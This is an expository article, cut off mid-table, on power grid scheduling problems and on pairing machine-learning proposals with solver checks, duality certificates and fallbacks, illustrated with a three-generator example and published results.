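# Learned proposals checked by solvers: what the arrangement guarantees in power grid operation and beyond

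## The grid problems, and what it means to propose and to check

Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to match from moment to moment, because the network stores almost no energy. In much of the United States, a non-profit regional grid operator keeps them matched. It runs both the transmission network and the wholesale market, and it chooses which power plants run and how much each produces. It makes these choices using a solver, a program that searches a mathematical description of the grid for the cheapest plan that breaks none of the rules.

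Solvers can be slow, so researchers have trained machine-learning models on past cases to guess all or part of the plan much faster. These guesses are not guaranteed to work, and may overload a line or leave a district short of power. One remedy is to have a conventional procedure check the model's guess, then accept it, repair it, or discard it and compute its own answer. The same arrangement could be used wherever a learned component is useful but unreliable and mistakes have serious consequences. Grids are a good place to study it because most of their rules are already written as equations.

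### What the operator computes, and when

A day ahead, the operator forecasts demand, plant owners offer electricity for each hour at a price, and the operator picks the lowest-cost mix that can meet the forecast, according to *Energy Markets*, a public guide from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). This has to happen early because large plants must start up well before they produce electricity, as FERC's *RTO in America* explains. **Unit commitment** means deciding which generators to switch on and off over the coming hours or days.

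During the day, conditions depart from the forecast, such as when a plant fails or the wind drops. About every 5 to 15 minutes, the operator solves the **economic dispatch** problem, recalculating how much each running generator should produce to meet actual demand at the lowest cost. In its basic form, economic dispatch takes the on/off choices as given and adjusts only the generators' output.

Both definitions leave out the power lines. Power flowing from plant to customer divides among all the available lines according to physics, rather than following a chosen route, and a line that carries too much overheats. **Optimal power flow** is dispatch that also accounts for the network's physics and limits. Its full form, AC optimal power flow, covers voltages, losses along the lines and reactive power, which is the part of an alternating current's power that swings back and forth without doing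 useful work but helps hold up the voltage. The equations are nonlinear, and a setting halfway between two workable ones may not work. A search can settle on a plan that is better than all similar plans but not the best overall. Castillo (2016), in *Essays on the ACOPF Problem*, classes the problem as NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable on every large case. Carpentier formulated the problem in 1962. Fifty years later, FERC's *Optimal Power Flow and Formulation Papers* reported that there was still no fast, robust way to solve it, and suggested that a good one might save tens of billions of dollars a year.

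The DC version is a linear approximation and, despite its name, does not model direct current. It leaves out reactive power, treats voltages as fixed, and either ignores losses or estimates them. Bienstock describes the order in which these problems are solved in slides for a webinar by the solver company Gurobi. The operator first solves unit commitment, then fixes the on/off choices and solves again for the outputs alone, which also yields market prices. The operator solves more accurate versions as the day goes on and, close to real time, solves DC optimal power flow every five minutes. Operators use AC models only for studies or to make sure that the dispatch is safe.

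Conventional practice already pairs a quick, approximate calculation with a more accurate check. The check is needed because solutions to approximate models generally do not satisfy the true power flow equations exactly (Molzahn and Hiskens, 2019). A plan is feasible only with respect to a stated problem, so one that satisfies every constraint of the DC problem may still violate an AC limit.

### Why speed matters

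Once the on/off choices are fixed, dispatch under the DC model is typically a linear program or close to one, which solvers handle quickly even at large sizes. Unit commitment is harder because each generator is either on or off. The standard method, branch-and-bound, splits the problem on one such choice, computes the lowest cost each half could possibly reach, and drops any half that cannot beat the best plan found so far. If it drops few halves, the number left to examine can double with each further choice. *Fast Relax-and-Round Unit Commitment with Economic Horizons* (2026) notes that running time grows exponentially in the worst case, and often in practice.

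*Optimization models and algorithms for the Unit Commitment problem* (2026) puts the day-ahead window at about three hours at most. Most of that time goes to verifying data and analysing the network, leaving the solver no more than 10 to 15 minutes. Meanwhile, the problems are growing. Data centers bring many small, fast-ramping generators with them, and there is talk of shortening the time steps from one hour to as little as five minutes, which would multiply the on/off choices by twelve. Since a market redesign, real-time dispatch in Texas has also included yes/no variables, according to *Tuning of Optimization Solver Configurations for SCED under RTC+B* (2026), a presentation by ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state. The presentation reports that the software did not reach the optimal solution in certain intervals.

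A solver that runs out of time can often still return the best plan it has found, and that plan may be usable. Slow solvers also have a less visible effect on the model, because modellers leave out generators, lengthen the time steps or shorten the horizon to get an answer in time. A faster method lets them restore that detail.

### A system of three generators

A small system illustrates most of what follows. Demand is 150 MW for one hour. Unit A is already on, and no unit has a minimum output.

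| Unit | Maximum output | Running cost | Start cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (already on) | 100 MW | $20/MWh | nothing to pay |
| B | 100 MW | $50/MWh | none |
| C | 60 MW | $30/MWh | $800 |

Unit A is the cheapest, so it runs at full output and supplies 100 MW for $2,000. The other 50 MW would cost $2,500 from B or $2,300 from C, which is $1,500 for the power plus $800 to start the unit. The cheapest plan therefore uses A and C and costs $4,300, compared with $4,500 for A and B.

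The margin is thin and depends on the forecast. Each megawatt-hour from C saves $20 compared with B, so C recovers its start cost only if it supplies more than 40 MW. At a demand of 130 MW, the operator should use B instead. Dispatch cannot make up for a poor commitment. If only A and B are on, even the best split between them costs $4,500.

### Proposer, checker and fallback

Suppose a neural network trained on thousands of past hours suggests a plan for the current hour. The network is the **proposer**, the learned component that supplies all or part of an answer but has no authority to act. A partial answer might be a few on/off choices. *Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that fixes some of these choices in advance and uses the solver to determine the rest. The **checker** is the procedure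 that decides whether the operator may use the proposal. The **fallback** is the method that supplies the answer when the checker rejects a proposal or the proposal arrives too late. On a grid, the natural fallback is the ordinary solver, starting from scratch.

The checker tests each proposal against a **specification**, the written conditions that an answer must meet. For the small system, the outputs must add up to 150 MW, no unit may exceed its maximum, and a unit that is off must produce nothing. A proposal of 80 MW from A and 70 MW from C adds up correctly but exceeds C's maximum, so the checker rejects it and the fallback runs. A proposal of 100 MW from A and 50 MW from B passes, even though it costs $200 more than necessary, because this specification has no condition on cost.

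The **trusted base** is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. Here it includes the checker's code, the fallback, the generator limits in the database and the 150 MW figure. The arrangement exists to keep the proposer out of the trusted base, so that engineers can retrain or replace the network without reassessing safety.

The input data stay in the list. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives an example. A program searches a sorted list for a number, reports that the number is absent, and points to the two neighbouring entries between which it would fall. Two comparisons confirm the report, but only if the list is in order, and checking that would mean reading all of it. The dispatch check depends on its inputs in the same way. If demand turns out to be 165 MW, a plan that passed at 150 MW falls short, even though the check was done correctly.

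### Finding an answer, checking it, and proving it the cheapest

Checking a plan for the small system takes one addition and a few comparisons, while finding one takes a search, and the difference widens fast as the grid grows. A grid with 100 generators and 24 hourly steps has 2,400 on/off choices, which can be combined in 2^2400 ways, a number with 723 digits. To check one proposed schedule, a program still only has to test its entries against a modest set of rules. AC physics adds some work, because if the proposal gives only generator outputs, the checker must first compute the resulting voltages and flows. That still takes far less computation than searching over all possible outputs.

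Checking that a plan is the cheapest is harder. Finding the $4,300 plan is enough to show that the $4,500 plan is not the cheapest, but showing that no plan costs less than $4,300 means ruling out every alternative. A person can do this by hand for three units, because there are only eight on/off combinations and four of them cannot reach 150 MW. Of the other four, A with B costs $4,500, A with C costs $4,300, all three together cost $4,300 with B idle, and B with C costs $7,100. Listing every combination this way is impossible when there are 2^2400 of them.

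*Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, a survey article on programs that justify their own output, describes the same asymmetry in a problem from logic, deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. A program can justify a "yes" by giving the assignment, but a "no" needs a proof that covers every assignment, and no known method keeps such proofs short in general. "Is there a plan cheaper than $4,300?" is a question of this type.

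Mathematicians have known since the 1950s how to check that a solution to a linear program is optimal. Each cost-minimizing linear program has a companion problem, its dual, and every feasible solution of the dual gives a lower limit on the original cost. If a plan's cost equals such a limit, the plan is the cheapest, and confirming this takes only arithmetic. This check works for linear DC dispatch with fixed on/off choices. It usually fails for unit commitment, because the yes/no choices leave a gap between the cheapest plan's cost and the highest such limit.

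How much work a check takes also depends on what the proposer supplies. To check a sorting program, for example, the checker must confirm that the output is in ascending order and that it contains exactly the items of the input. Checking the order takes one pass, but a program that always printed 1, 2, 3 would pass that test alone. The self-certification article calls the second check essentially as hard as sorting. If the program also reports where in the input each item came from, the second check takes only one more pass.

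### Where the idea comes from

People have long checked results by easier means than the ones that produced them. McConnell and colleagues find a partial test for multiplication in al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra. The modern theory began in 1988 with the computer scientist Manuel Blum. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1989) defined a checker that tests a program's answer on one particular input, not whether the program is right in general. The checker may run the program again on other inputs and may make random choices. It very probably accepts if the program is right on every input, and very probably rejects if the answer being checked is wrong. If that answer is right but the program errs on other inputs, the definition allows the checker to accept or reject. For a grid with a fallback, rejecting a correct answer in this way would only lose time.

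Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began working on checking because of a bug in their software library, LEDA. Version 2.0 included a test of whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, and it wrongly rejected some drawable networks. The test answered only "no", so users had nothing to examine. The next version gave evidence for each answer that a simple checker could confirm, although the first attempt was much slower than the uncertified test. McConnell and colleagues developed a general account of certifying algorithms from such cases, and by 2010 they knew of more than a hundred such algorithms. Unlike Blum and Kannan, they require the program to supply the evidence and the checker to be simple, since they assume that people can write only the simplest programs without error. Beyer (2025), in *Certifying Software Verification*, applied this approach to the tools that verify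 other software.

When a certifying program fails its check, it has a bug that someone can fix. A neural network may still fail occasionally however long it is trained, and the grid needs an answer regardless. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) supplies a fallback, again using sorting as the example. An unverified fast sorter runs under a timer and may only rearrange the items, never add, change or delete one. A verified routine then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the sorter is late or wrong, bubble sort, which is slow but formally verified, sorts the items instead. The output is correct whatever replaces the fast sorter, and Sha includes a human among the possible replacements. At worst, the user waits for the timer to run out and then for bubble sort to finish. A grid operator has to allow for that wait. If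 the answer is due in 15 minutes and the fallback needs 10, the proposer and the checker have 5 minutes between them.

Sha had already applied the principle to control systems in 2001, in the Simplex architecture, where a simple trusted controller can take over from a complex one. Crenshaw (2008) describes this as keeping the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) traces its own system for engineering and space operations to Simplex. In that system, learned models propose, a rules engine checks every consequential action, and validated physics is the final authority. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter rule for language models in grid software. The model may interpret a request and choose the tools, but a number reaches the operator only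 if a trusted tool computed it and it then passed an explicit check. Under that rule, a language model could not itself propose 100 MW from A and 50 MW from C, and could only call the solver.

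## Choosing what the learned part may propose

Unit commitment researchers usually give the learned part more to do than Rojas and colleagues allow. Some let it write the whole schedule, while others use it only to hint at where the solver should look first. Xavier, Qiu and Ahmed (2019), in *Learning to Solve Large-Scale Security-Constrained Unit Commitment Problems*, describe a solver that receives such hints along with the problem, and note that a hint can affect both the quality of the answer and the solving time.

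Whether a learned hint can affect the solver's guarantee depends on whether it changes the problem. A solver's result applies only to the problem it solves, and some hints replace the operator's problem with a smaller or looser one.

The solver's verdict covers feasibility and cost. The **optimality gap** is how far a plan's cost lies above the lowest possible cost. That lowest cost is unknown during the search, so the solver maintains a lower bound that no feasible plan can beat. It reports the distance between its best plan's cost and that bound as a **certified gap**, a proven upper limit on the true gap. Solvers normally stop once the certified gap falls below a set tolerance, such as 0.1%.

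| Proposal | What the solver's verdict covers | What restores a verdict on the original problem |
|---|---|---|
| A complete answer | At most, the best outputs for the proposed schedule | Test the answer against every constraint, and compare its cost with a lower bound for the original problem |
| A warm start | The original problem | Nothing further |
| A list of constraints to enforce | A looser problem: the lower bound carries over, but feasibility may not | Test the answer against the full list, add the constraints it breaks and solve again |
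| On/off decisions to fix | A smaller problem: feasibility carries over, but the gap may not | Compare the cost with a lower bound for the original problem, or release the decisions and continue solving |
| The order of the search | The original problem | Nothing further |

### Complete answers

If a model supplies every on/off choice, only a linear program for the outputs remains. Solving it gives the cheapest way to run the proposed units, but doesn't show whether a different choice of units would cost less.

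Fritz, Makrides and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Fix*, tested this on a simplified model of the Irish power system, with 51 thermal generators and a 72-hour horizon. The model comes from an Electric Power Research Institute competition, which the team won with a more cautious method. In this test, they simply rounded each predicted probability to on or off. Only 58 of the 525 schedules were feasible, and most of those were very expensive.

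High accuracy does not prevent this. In *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment*, Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues (2026) show a schedule for the same system that matched the reference in 98.7% of its entries but was still infeasible because it broke the rules on how long a unit must stay on or off after switching. A schedule has 51 × 72 = 3,672 entries, so about 48 were wrong, and a single wrong entry can break a rule.

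Za'ter and colleagues therefore repair the prediction before using it. Their program first extends each unit's on and off periods to the required minimum and switches on cheap units until there is enough capacity. It then switches off expensive surplus units and trims the start and end of periods in which a unit does little work. A solver then starts from the repaired schedule, with the most confident predictions fixed. The full procedure produced a feasible schedule in every test case. In about a fifth of the cases, the schedule was also cheaper than the one the solver found alone, which is possible because the solver could stop at a gap of 0.25%.

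### Warm starts and search order

A **warm start** is a suggested starting point for the search. It need not be complete or even feasible, since modern solvers can fill in missing values and repair some errors. Xavier and colleagues copy an on/off value from similar past solutions only when more than 90% of them agree, and leave the rest to the solver. A warm start doesn't change the problem, so the solver's final verdict still applies to the full problem. In AC optimal power flow, however, a different start can lead to a different local optimum.

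The gain in speed may be small. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026) trained a scheduling model on the Irish system in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, first by imitating a solver's schedules and then by trial and error. They gave the model's schedules to the open-source solver HiGHS as starting plans, with a limit of 100 seconds per case. The solver ran only about 1.1 times faster, because it spent most of its time raising the lower bound, which a good starting plan does little to speed up.

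The warm start did more to improve the plans available at the deadline. Without it, the solver ran out of time in 42% of cases, and its plans cost on average 2.4% more than the best known. With it, the excess fell to 0.07%. A simple rule that switches on units in order of cost did nearly as well, at 0.10%, so most of this benefit did not require learning. Warm starts may help more on other systems. Xavier and colleagues worked with networks of up to 6,515 buses (the connection points of a grid). On their hard cases, the solver found a strong bound early and spent much of its time looking for a good plan.

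Search order also affects the other half of the solver's work, which is raising the lower bound on cost. In the three-generator system, letting the on/off choices take fractional values turns the problem into a linear program, called its linear relaxation. The solver can then switch unit C five-sixths on, pay five-sixths of its start cost and draw 50 MW from it, for a total of $4,166.67. Although a real plan cannot switch a unit partly on, this total is a valid lower bound because no real plan can cost less.

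Suppose the solver next splits the problem on unit C. With C off, the cost is at least $4,500. With C on, it is at least $4,300, and a real plan costs exactly that, so the search is over. If the solver splits on unit B first, the bound stays at $4,166.67 in both halves, and the solver still has to split on C in each.

Hu, Zhao and Yue (2025), in *From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization*, trained a neural network to rank the on/off choices by how early the solver should split on them. Average solving time over 1,000 cases fell from 1.79 to 1.64 seconds, though on some very easy cases computing the ranking took more time than it saved. Nair and colleagues replaced the hand-made splitting rules in another solver, SCIP, with a learned rule, and *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Exact Classical Solvers* (2025) notes that the solver remained exact. A bad splitting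 order can still leave a large gap when time runs out, but the solver will report that gap correctly.

Hu and colleagues also use a language model to write the optimization problem itself from a description in ordinary English. The solver then checks solutions only against the problem the language model wrote, so a rule the model omits goes unenforced unless a separate check catches the omission.

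A solver can even use a learned estimate in its calculations without invalidating its bound. In *Learning to Solve Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problems with Quality Guarantees* (2026), the operator must commit units before knowing which of several scenarios will occur, and a neural network estimates the cost that will follow. The solver may override the estimate, subject to a penalty. It computes the lower bound separately, from exact solutions of the scenario problems. A poor estimate therefore misdirects the search and wastes time, but the certified gap remains valid.

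### Leaving constraints out

Operators plan for the grid to survive the failure of any single line. In the optimization model, this means a limit for every combination of line, possible failure and hour. For networks with more than 10,000 lines, Xavier and colleagues put the total in the hundreds of millions. Very few of these limits affect the answer, so a learned model that predicts which ones do could let the solver ignore the rest.

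Leaving out a constraint enlarges the set of allowed answers. Suppose the line from unit C in the small system can carry only 45 MW. The cheapest plan then uses 100 MW from A, 45 MW from C and 5 MW from B, and costs $4,400. If the proposer leaves out the line limit, the solver returns the earlier plan, with 50 MW from C, and reports a cost of $4,300 and a zero gap. That plan overloads the line by 5 MW.

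The $4,300 is still useful because removing a constraint can never make the cheapest plan more expensive. Any lower bound for the looser problem therefore also holds for the full one. If the plan had passed a check against all the constraints, its certified gap would have held for the full problem too.

Xavier and colleagues build the check into a loop. The solver starts with only the predicted constraints. The program then calculates the flow on every line under every failure, adds constraints for some of the worst violations (at most 15 for each hour), and solves again, until it finds no violations. If the prediction misses a constraint, the loop needs more rounds but reaches the same result. Including an unnecessary constraint usually takes less time than another round, so they include any constraint that at least 10% of similar past cases needed. With learned constraint lists and warm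 starts, the solver ran 4.3 times faster on average and kept its optimality guarantee. Also fixing decisions in advance raised the speedup to 10.2 times but gave up the guarantee, though they saw no loss of quality in their tests.

### Fixing decisions in advance

A **restriction** makes a problem smaller by fixing some decisions before the solver starts. All the original rules still apply, so any feasible answer to the restricted problem is also feasible for the original. However, the restriction may rule out the cheapest answer.

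Suppose the proposer fixes unit C off in the small system, at the original demand of 150 MW and with no line limit. The solver finds a $4,500 plan that runs A and B, proves that the restricted problem has no cheaper plan, and reports a zero gap. The true optimum is $4,300, so the true gap is 4.7%. If the proposer had fixed unit B off instead, the solver would have found the $4,300 plan and again reported a zero gap. The operator cannot tell from the reported gap which restriction was harmless.

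A bound for the original problem does help. With unit C free again, the linear relaxation gives $4,166.67. The $4,500 plan is $333.33 above that, a certified gap of 8.0%. This overstates the true gap of 4.7%, because the relaxation allows C to be partly on, but it is valid for the problem the operator wanted to solve. Alternatively, the operator can release unit C and let the solver continue, with the $4,500 plan as a warm start. The solver would then find the $4,300 plan, but would use some of the time that the restriction was meant to save.

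A restriction can also remove every feasible answer. If B and C are both fixed off, only 100 MW is available to meet a demand of 150 MW. The solver reports that the problem is infeasible, and the fallback has to solve it without the restriction.

In *Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees*, Wang and colleagues use a language model, GPT-4o, to choose the restriction. They give it the generators' output limits, minimum on and off times and initial states, along with demand for each hour. They also include past schedules from days with similar demand, where available. The model returns a list of units to fix on or off at particular hours. The prompt limits how many units it may fix in each hour and instructs it to fix fewer when it is uncertain. The model receives no data on lines, ramping or reserves, which only the solver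 handles. An optional screening step has the model produce a new list if the units left free could not meet demand.

The proof by Wang and colleagues has two steps. First, fixing a decision adds an equation and removes no existing rule, so any plan that satisfies the restricted problem, if one exists, also satisfies the original. Second, the restricted problem allows only some of the original's plans, so its lowest cost cannot be below the original's, but the proof does not limit how much higher it can be. They acknowledge that the solver certifies optimality only within the restricted problem, so the "guarantees" in their title cover feasibility but not optimality in the original problem.

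Most of the evidence on cost comes from a test grid with 73 buses:

| Source of the fixed decisions | Solving time | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| None fixed | 1,149 s | – |
| Random choice, about 10% of decisions | 3,005 s | 6.1% |
| Clusters of similar past days | 715 s | 0.36% |
| Most similar past days | 558 s | under 0.30% |
| GPT-4o, with past schedules | 172 s | under 0.30% |
| GPT-4o, without past schedules | 189 s | 2.18% |

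Fixing decisions at random nearly tripled the solving time, which suggests that the choice of decisions to fix matters more than their number, though this test used only a single day. The language model's advantage over simpler methods varies. On the largest test system, the model cut the solving time from 823 to 112 seconds, while both methods based on similar past days took about 131 seconds.

The extra cost grew as demand departed further from the usual pattern. Wang and colleagues added random noise to hourly demand, and at noise levels of 20% to 40% the restricted plans cost 3.0% to 3.8% more than the full solver's. The largest extra cost was about $130,000 for one day. They could measure the extra cost only because they had also solved the full problem. An operator who adopts the method to avoid that calculation would see a small gap reported every day, even on days when the extra cost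 was high.

Fritz and colleagues tried to control this cost when deciding how confident a prediction must be before the program fixes it. The usual approach sets one threshold for all generators. When they fixed every decision predicted with more than 90% confidence, the average gap was 2.7%, but the worst was 96%. The gap is the difference between the plan's cost and a lower bound for the full problem, divided by the plan's cost, so a 96% gap means that the plan cost about 25 times the bound. Their model allows unmet demand at a very high price, which probably explains how such an expensive plan could still count as feasible. Raising the threshold to 99% cut the worst gap to 1.1% but reduced the speed-up from about 14 times to 4.

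Their own method, which won the competition, sets separate thresholds for each generator. It searches for thresholds that fix as many decisions as possible while allowing a plan within a chosen cost tolerance on every validation case. With a tolerance of 1%, the solver ran about 21 times faster and the average gap was 0.48%. On new cases the worst gap was 6.6%, and one case in 525 had no feasible answer. The tolerance held on the cases used to set the thresholds, but it is not guaranteed on others. They suggest letting the solver reverse a limited number of the fixed decisions, for example 20, as a safeguard.

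Models with similar average results can differ greatly in the worst case. Pramita and O'Sullivan fixed only confident decisions to keep a unit off, because fixing units on had raised costs by 1.6% in a trial run. They compared a model that only imitated the solver's schedules with one that then also learned from the costs of its own decisions. Both gave speed-ups of about six times. The imitating model's plans cost on average 0.23% more than the best known plans, and 27.9% more in the worst case. For the other model, the figures were 0.19% and 4.5%. The imitating model could be confidently wrong in situations that its training examples did not cover.

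### When learning beats a fixed list

Papers on learned constraint lists usually report how much faster the reduced problem solves than the full one. In *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?*, Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi (2026) compared learned lists with a simpler alternative. They recorded every constraint that affected the answer in any training case and enforced that list every time.

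Their argument starts from the cost of including a constraint a case does not need, which they call the **price of a spare**. This cost is nearly zero in dispatch. If the cheapest plan already stays strictly within a limit, enforcing that limit leaves the plan and its cost unchanged. (The proof requires a convex problem with a single cheapest plan, so they add a small quadratic term to the cost.) A fixed list that contains every constraint a case needs therefore gives the exact optimum, and no learned selection can improve on its cost.

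They express the expected advantage of a learned selection as

A = π(|U| − E|S|) + (p_fixed − p_learned)κ

Here |U| is the length of the fixed list, E|S| is the average number of constraints a case needs, and π is the extra work each unneeded constraint adds. The two probabilities are the chances that the fixed list and the learned selection omit a needed constraint, and κ is the work needed to repair an omission. Setting p_learned to zero gives the largest possible gain from a perfect selector, which a designer can estimate before training anything.

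They tested the argument on DC dispatch with single-line failures. They trained a neural network for each of two grids on 10,000 cases and tested it on 3,000 more, with demand at each bus varying by up to 20%. On the 118-bus grid, the fixed list held nine of 3,637 candidate constraints. Both methods took about 1.2 milliseconds, compared with 286 for the full problem. Before repair, the learned selection broke a limit in 4.1% of cases and the fixed list in none.

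On the 500-bus network, the learned selection was about 80,000 times faster than solving the full problem. The fixed list was about 78,000 times faster, taking 2.22 milliseconds instead of 2.15, and again broke no limits. Nearly all of the speed-up therefore came from solving a small problem rather than from choosing a new one each time. The lists also did not grow with the grid. Across 43 networks with up to 9,591 buses, the median length was five constraints.

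Fixed lists have a weakness too, because they contain only the constraints found in the training cases. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi also tested versions of each network with one component out of service. On the 118-bus network, a list of every constraint seen in one group of these versions still missed a needed constraint in 16.9% of new versions. They found no such failures on the 2,000-bus network. A fixed list therefore also needs the check against the full set of constraints, unless the operator accepts some chance of an omission.

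Unit commitment is different because a spare generator that is on costs money, since it burns fuel whether or not anyone needs its power. In tests covering one period at a time, the best fixed schedule cost between 3.7% and 12% more than schedules solved separately for each case. The excess was greater when idle units were more expensive or demand varied more. Over 24-hour days, the excess was nearly 10%.

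For these longer cases, they trained a network to predict the schedule, added a repair step that switches on the cheapest available units in any period when demand could not otherwise be met, and then solved a linear program for the outputs. On the 118-bus system, the schedules for all 43 test days were feasible and cost 2.9% more than the solver's on average, and each took 60 milliseconds instead of 9.6 seconds. On the 500-bus system, the schedules for all 30 days were feasible and cost 0.2% more, but the procedure was only 16 times faster than the solver. Without the repair step, the schedules were infeasible on 95% of days for the smaller system and on all days for the larger one.

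These results support the repair step more strongly than they support the neural network. An older method by Pineda and Morales tries the schedules of the 50 most similar past days and keeps the cheapest that works. On the 118-bus system, it was ten times faster than the network with repair, and its plans cost only 0.23% more than the solver's. However, it found no workable schedule on 3 of the 43 days for that system and 5 of the 30 days for the larger one. Adding the same repair step would make this method a strong alternative to the network.

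The cost figures also depend on the solver's stopping rule. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi let the solver stop at an optimality gap of 5% when it produced the reference schedules for these tests, so a plan that costs 0.2% more than a reference schedule could still cost over 5% more than the cheapest possible schedule.

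## Choosing what the checker must establish, and the certificates that show it

Comparing a proposal with one other plan, even a solver's, shows nothing about the plans that nobody has computed.

An operator may want the checker to establish that a proposed plan is feasible, that its cost is within a stated gap of the lowest possible cost, or that no feasible plan exists. The checker can establish feasibility from the plan and the rules alone. The other two claims concern every possible plan, so the checker also needs a **certificate**, which is data that lets it confirm the claim with a simple calculation, without trusting whoever produced the data.

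The claims a checker must establish depend on the decision. Checking that a plan is feasible protects the equipment and the supply. A market operator also has to show that the plan is not needlessly expensive. An operator who believes that no feasible plan exists may disconnect customers, so a false report of infeasibility can cause unnecessary outages.

The checker has to test feasibility before cost. The engineer Kyri Baker says in MIT's *A faster problem-solving tool that guarantees feasibility* (2025) that for a power grid, "close to optimal means nothing without feasibility". In the three-generator system with unit C off, 100 MW from A and 45 MW from B costs $4,250, less than the true optimum of $4,500, but leaves 5 MW of demand unserved. Real predictions can mislead in the same way. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared learned methods for optimal power flow on common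 test grids. On a 300-bus DC problem, the plans from a simple linear regression cost on average 0.003% less than the optimum, but they broke network limits.

### Prices that prove a lower bound

With C off, unit A can supply up to 100 MW at $20/MWh and unit B up to 100 MW at $50/MWh. Write a and b for their outputs. Every feasible plan has a + b = 150, so adding λ(150 − a − b) to its cost adds zero, whatever number λ is:

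20a + 50b = 150λ + (20 − λ)a + (50 − λ)b

Now forget the demand and let each output take whatever value between 0 and 100 makes its own term smallest. If λ is above a unit's running cost, that value is full output, and otherwise it is zero. The right-hand side therefore cannot fall below

L(λ) = 150λ − 100 × max(0, λ − 20) − 100 × max(0, λ − 50)

and no feasible plan can cost less than L(λ). The number λ acts as a trial price for electricity, at which each unit decides for itself whether to run. A price of $50 gives a bound of $4,500, exactly the lowest cost. A price of $49.80 gives $4,490. An absurd price of $200 gives −$3,000, which is a useless bound but still a true one.

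This is an instance of **weak duality**. A linear program minimizes c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, and its dual maximizes y·b over prices y ≥ 0, one for each constraint, with Aᵀy = c. For any feasible x and y, c·x = y·(Ax) ≥ y·b. The equality follows from Aᵀy = c, and the inequality from y ≥ 0 and Ax ≥ b. In the small system, the limits on A and B also have prices, which the formula for L(λ) sets implicitly. At λ = $49.80, the price is $29.80 for A's upper limit and $0.20 for B's lower limit.

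To confirm the bound, a checker verifies the conditions on y and evaluates y·b. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) points out that the checker can do this independently of the solver that produced the prices. The prices could also come from a neural network.

Suppose, then, that one neural network proposes outputs, another proposes a price, and the operator accepts plans with a certified gap of at most 1%. The checker divides the difference between cost and bound by the bound:

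| Outputs (A, B) | Cost | Price | Bound | Certified gap | True gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99, 51 MW | $4,530 | $49.80 | $4,490 | 0.89% | 0.67% | Accept |
| 95, 55 MW | $4,650 | $48 | $4,400 | 5.7% | 3.3% | Refuse |
| 99, 51 MW | $4,530 | $48 | $4,400 | 3.0% | 0.67% | Refuse |

The checker doesn't have access to the true gap, so in the last row it rejects a good plan because the price was poor. A poor price can waste time, but it cannot make the checker accept a bad plan, because every price gives a valid bound.

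The same formula can show that no plan exists. If B and C are both off, the bound becomes 2,000 + 50λ for any price λ above $20, which has no upper limit. No finite cost could satisfy the bound at every such price, so there is no feasible plan. *Convex duality contracts for production-grade mathematical optimization* (2026) states the general theorem that if the dual has a direction in which the bound improves without limit, the original problem is infeasible.

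Equivalently, the checker can add up constraints and look for a contradiction. Here, "A supplies at least 150 MW" and "A supplies at most 100 MW" add up to 0 ≥ 50. On a large grid, the certificate is a list of weights for the constraints, called a Farkas certificate, and the checker confirms it by adding up the weighted constraints in the same way. According to *Goldfarb-Idnani Revisited* (2026), a classic method for quadratic programs already has these weights when it can make no further progress, so it can return a proof of infeasibility without extra computation.

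### Running the solver only when the certificate falls short

Learned dispatch models can average gaps below 1% and still produce occasional plans with gaps above 100%. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, use duality to pick out the bad ones as they occur. They train two neural networks, one for plans and one for prices, and run them as follows:

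1. Given the demand at every bus, the networks predict outputs and prices.
2. Repair steps adjust both predictions so that each satisfies its own constraints.
3. The program computes the gap between the plan's cost and the bound from the prices.
4. If the gap is within the user's tolerance, the program returns the plan. If not, it runs a conventional solver.

The resulting guarantee takes two lines to prove. When the program runs the solver, the answer is optimal, assuming the solver works. When it returns a prediction, the plan's distance from the optimum is at most its distance from the bound, which is within the tolerance. The guarantee holds however the networks were trained. Percentage gaps are calculated by dividing by the bound, as in the table above. Because the bound is never above the true optimum, this can only overstate the gap.

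The network's final layer keeps each unit's output within its limits, and the repair starts from those outputs. If their total falls short of demand, every unit increases its output by the same fraction of its spare capacity. If the total is too high, every unit moves down towards its minimum in the same way. For example, 98.75 MW from A and 38.75 MW from B is 12.5 MW short. The two units have 62.5 MW of spare capacity between them, so each adds a fifth of its own, which gives 99 MW and 51 MW, the accepted plan above. The program then computes the line flows. It allows overloads at a high penalty, so a plan that overloads a line still counts as feasible.

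To repair the prices, the program keeps the predicted system-wide price and the predicted value for each line, and computes the prices on all the individual limits using expressions like max(0, λ − 20). This gives the best bound those predictions allow.

The gap also serves as the training loss. Computing it doesn't require knowing the optimum, so Klamkin and colleagues did not have to solve any training examples. They drew 20,480 new demand patterns in each of 5,000 rounds, about 100 million in total. They compared the average gap with a loss that counts only the part of each gap above 1%. The reasoning behind the second loss is that, with a 1% tolerance, shrinking a gap from 1.2% to 0.9% saves a solver run, but shrinking one from 0.8% to 0.3% does not.

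They tested the method on 240,000 new demand patterns for each of three models of the European grid, as many as a one-day hourly simulation with 10,000 scenarios would need. The table gives the speedup over the solver alone at each tolerance:

| Grid | Training loss | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 buses | Average gap | 168 | 589 | 1,646 |
| 1,354 buses | Excess over 1% | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
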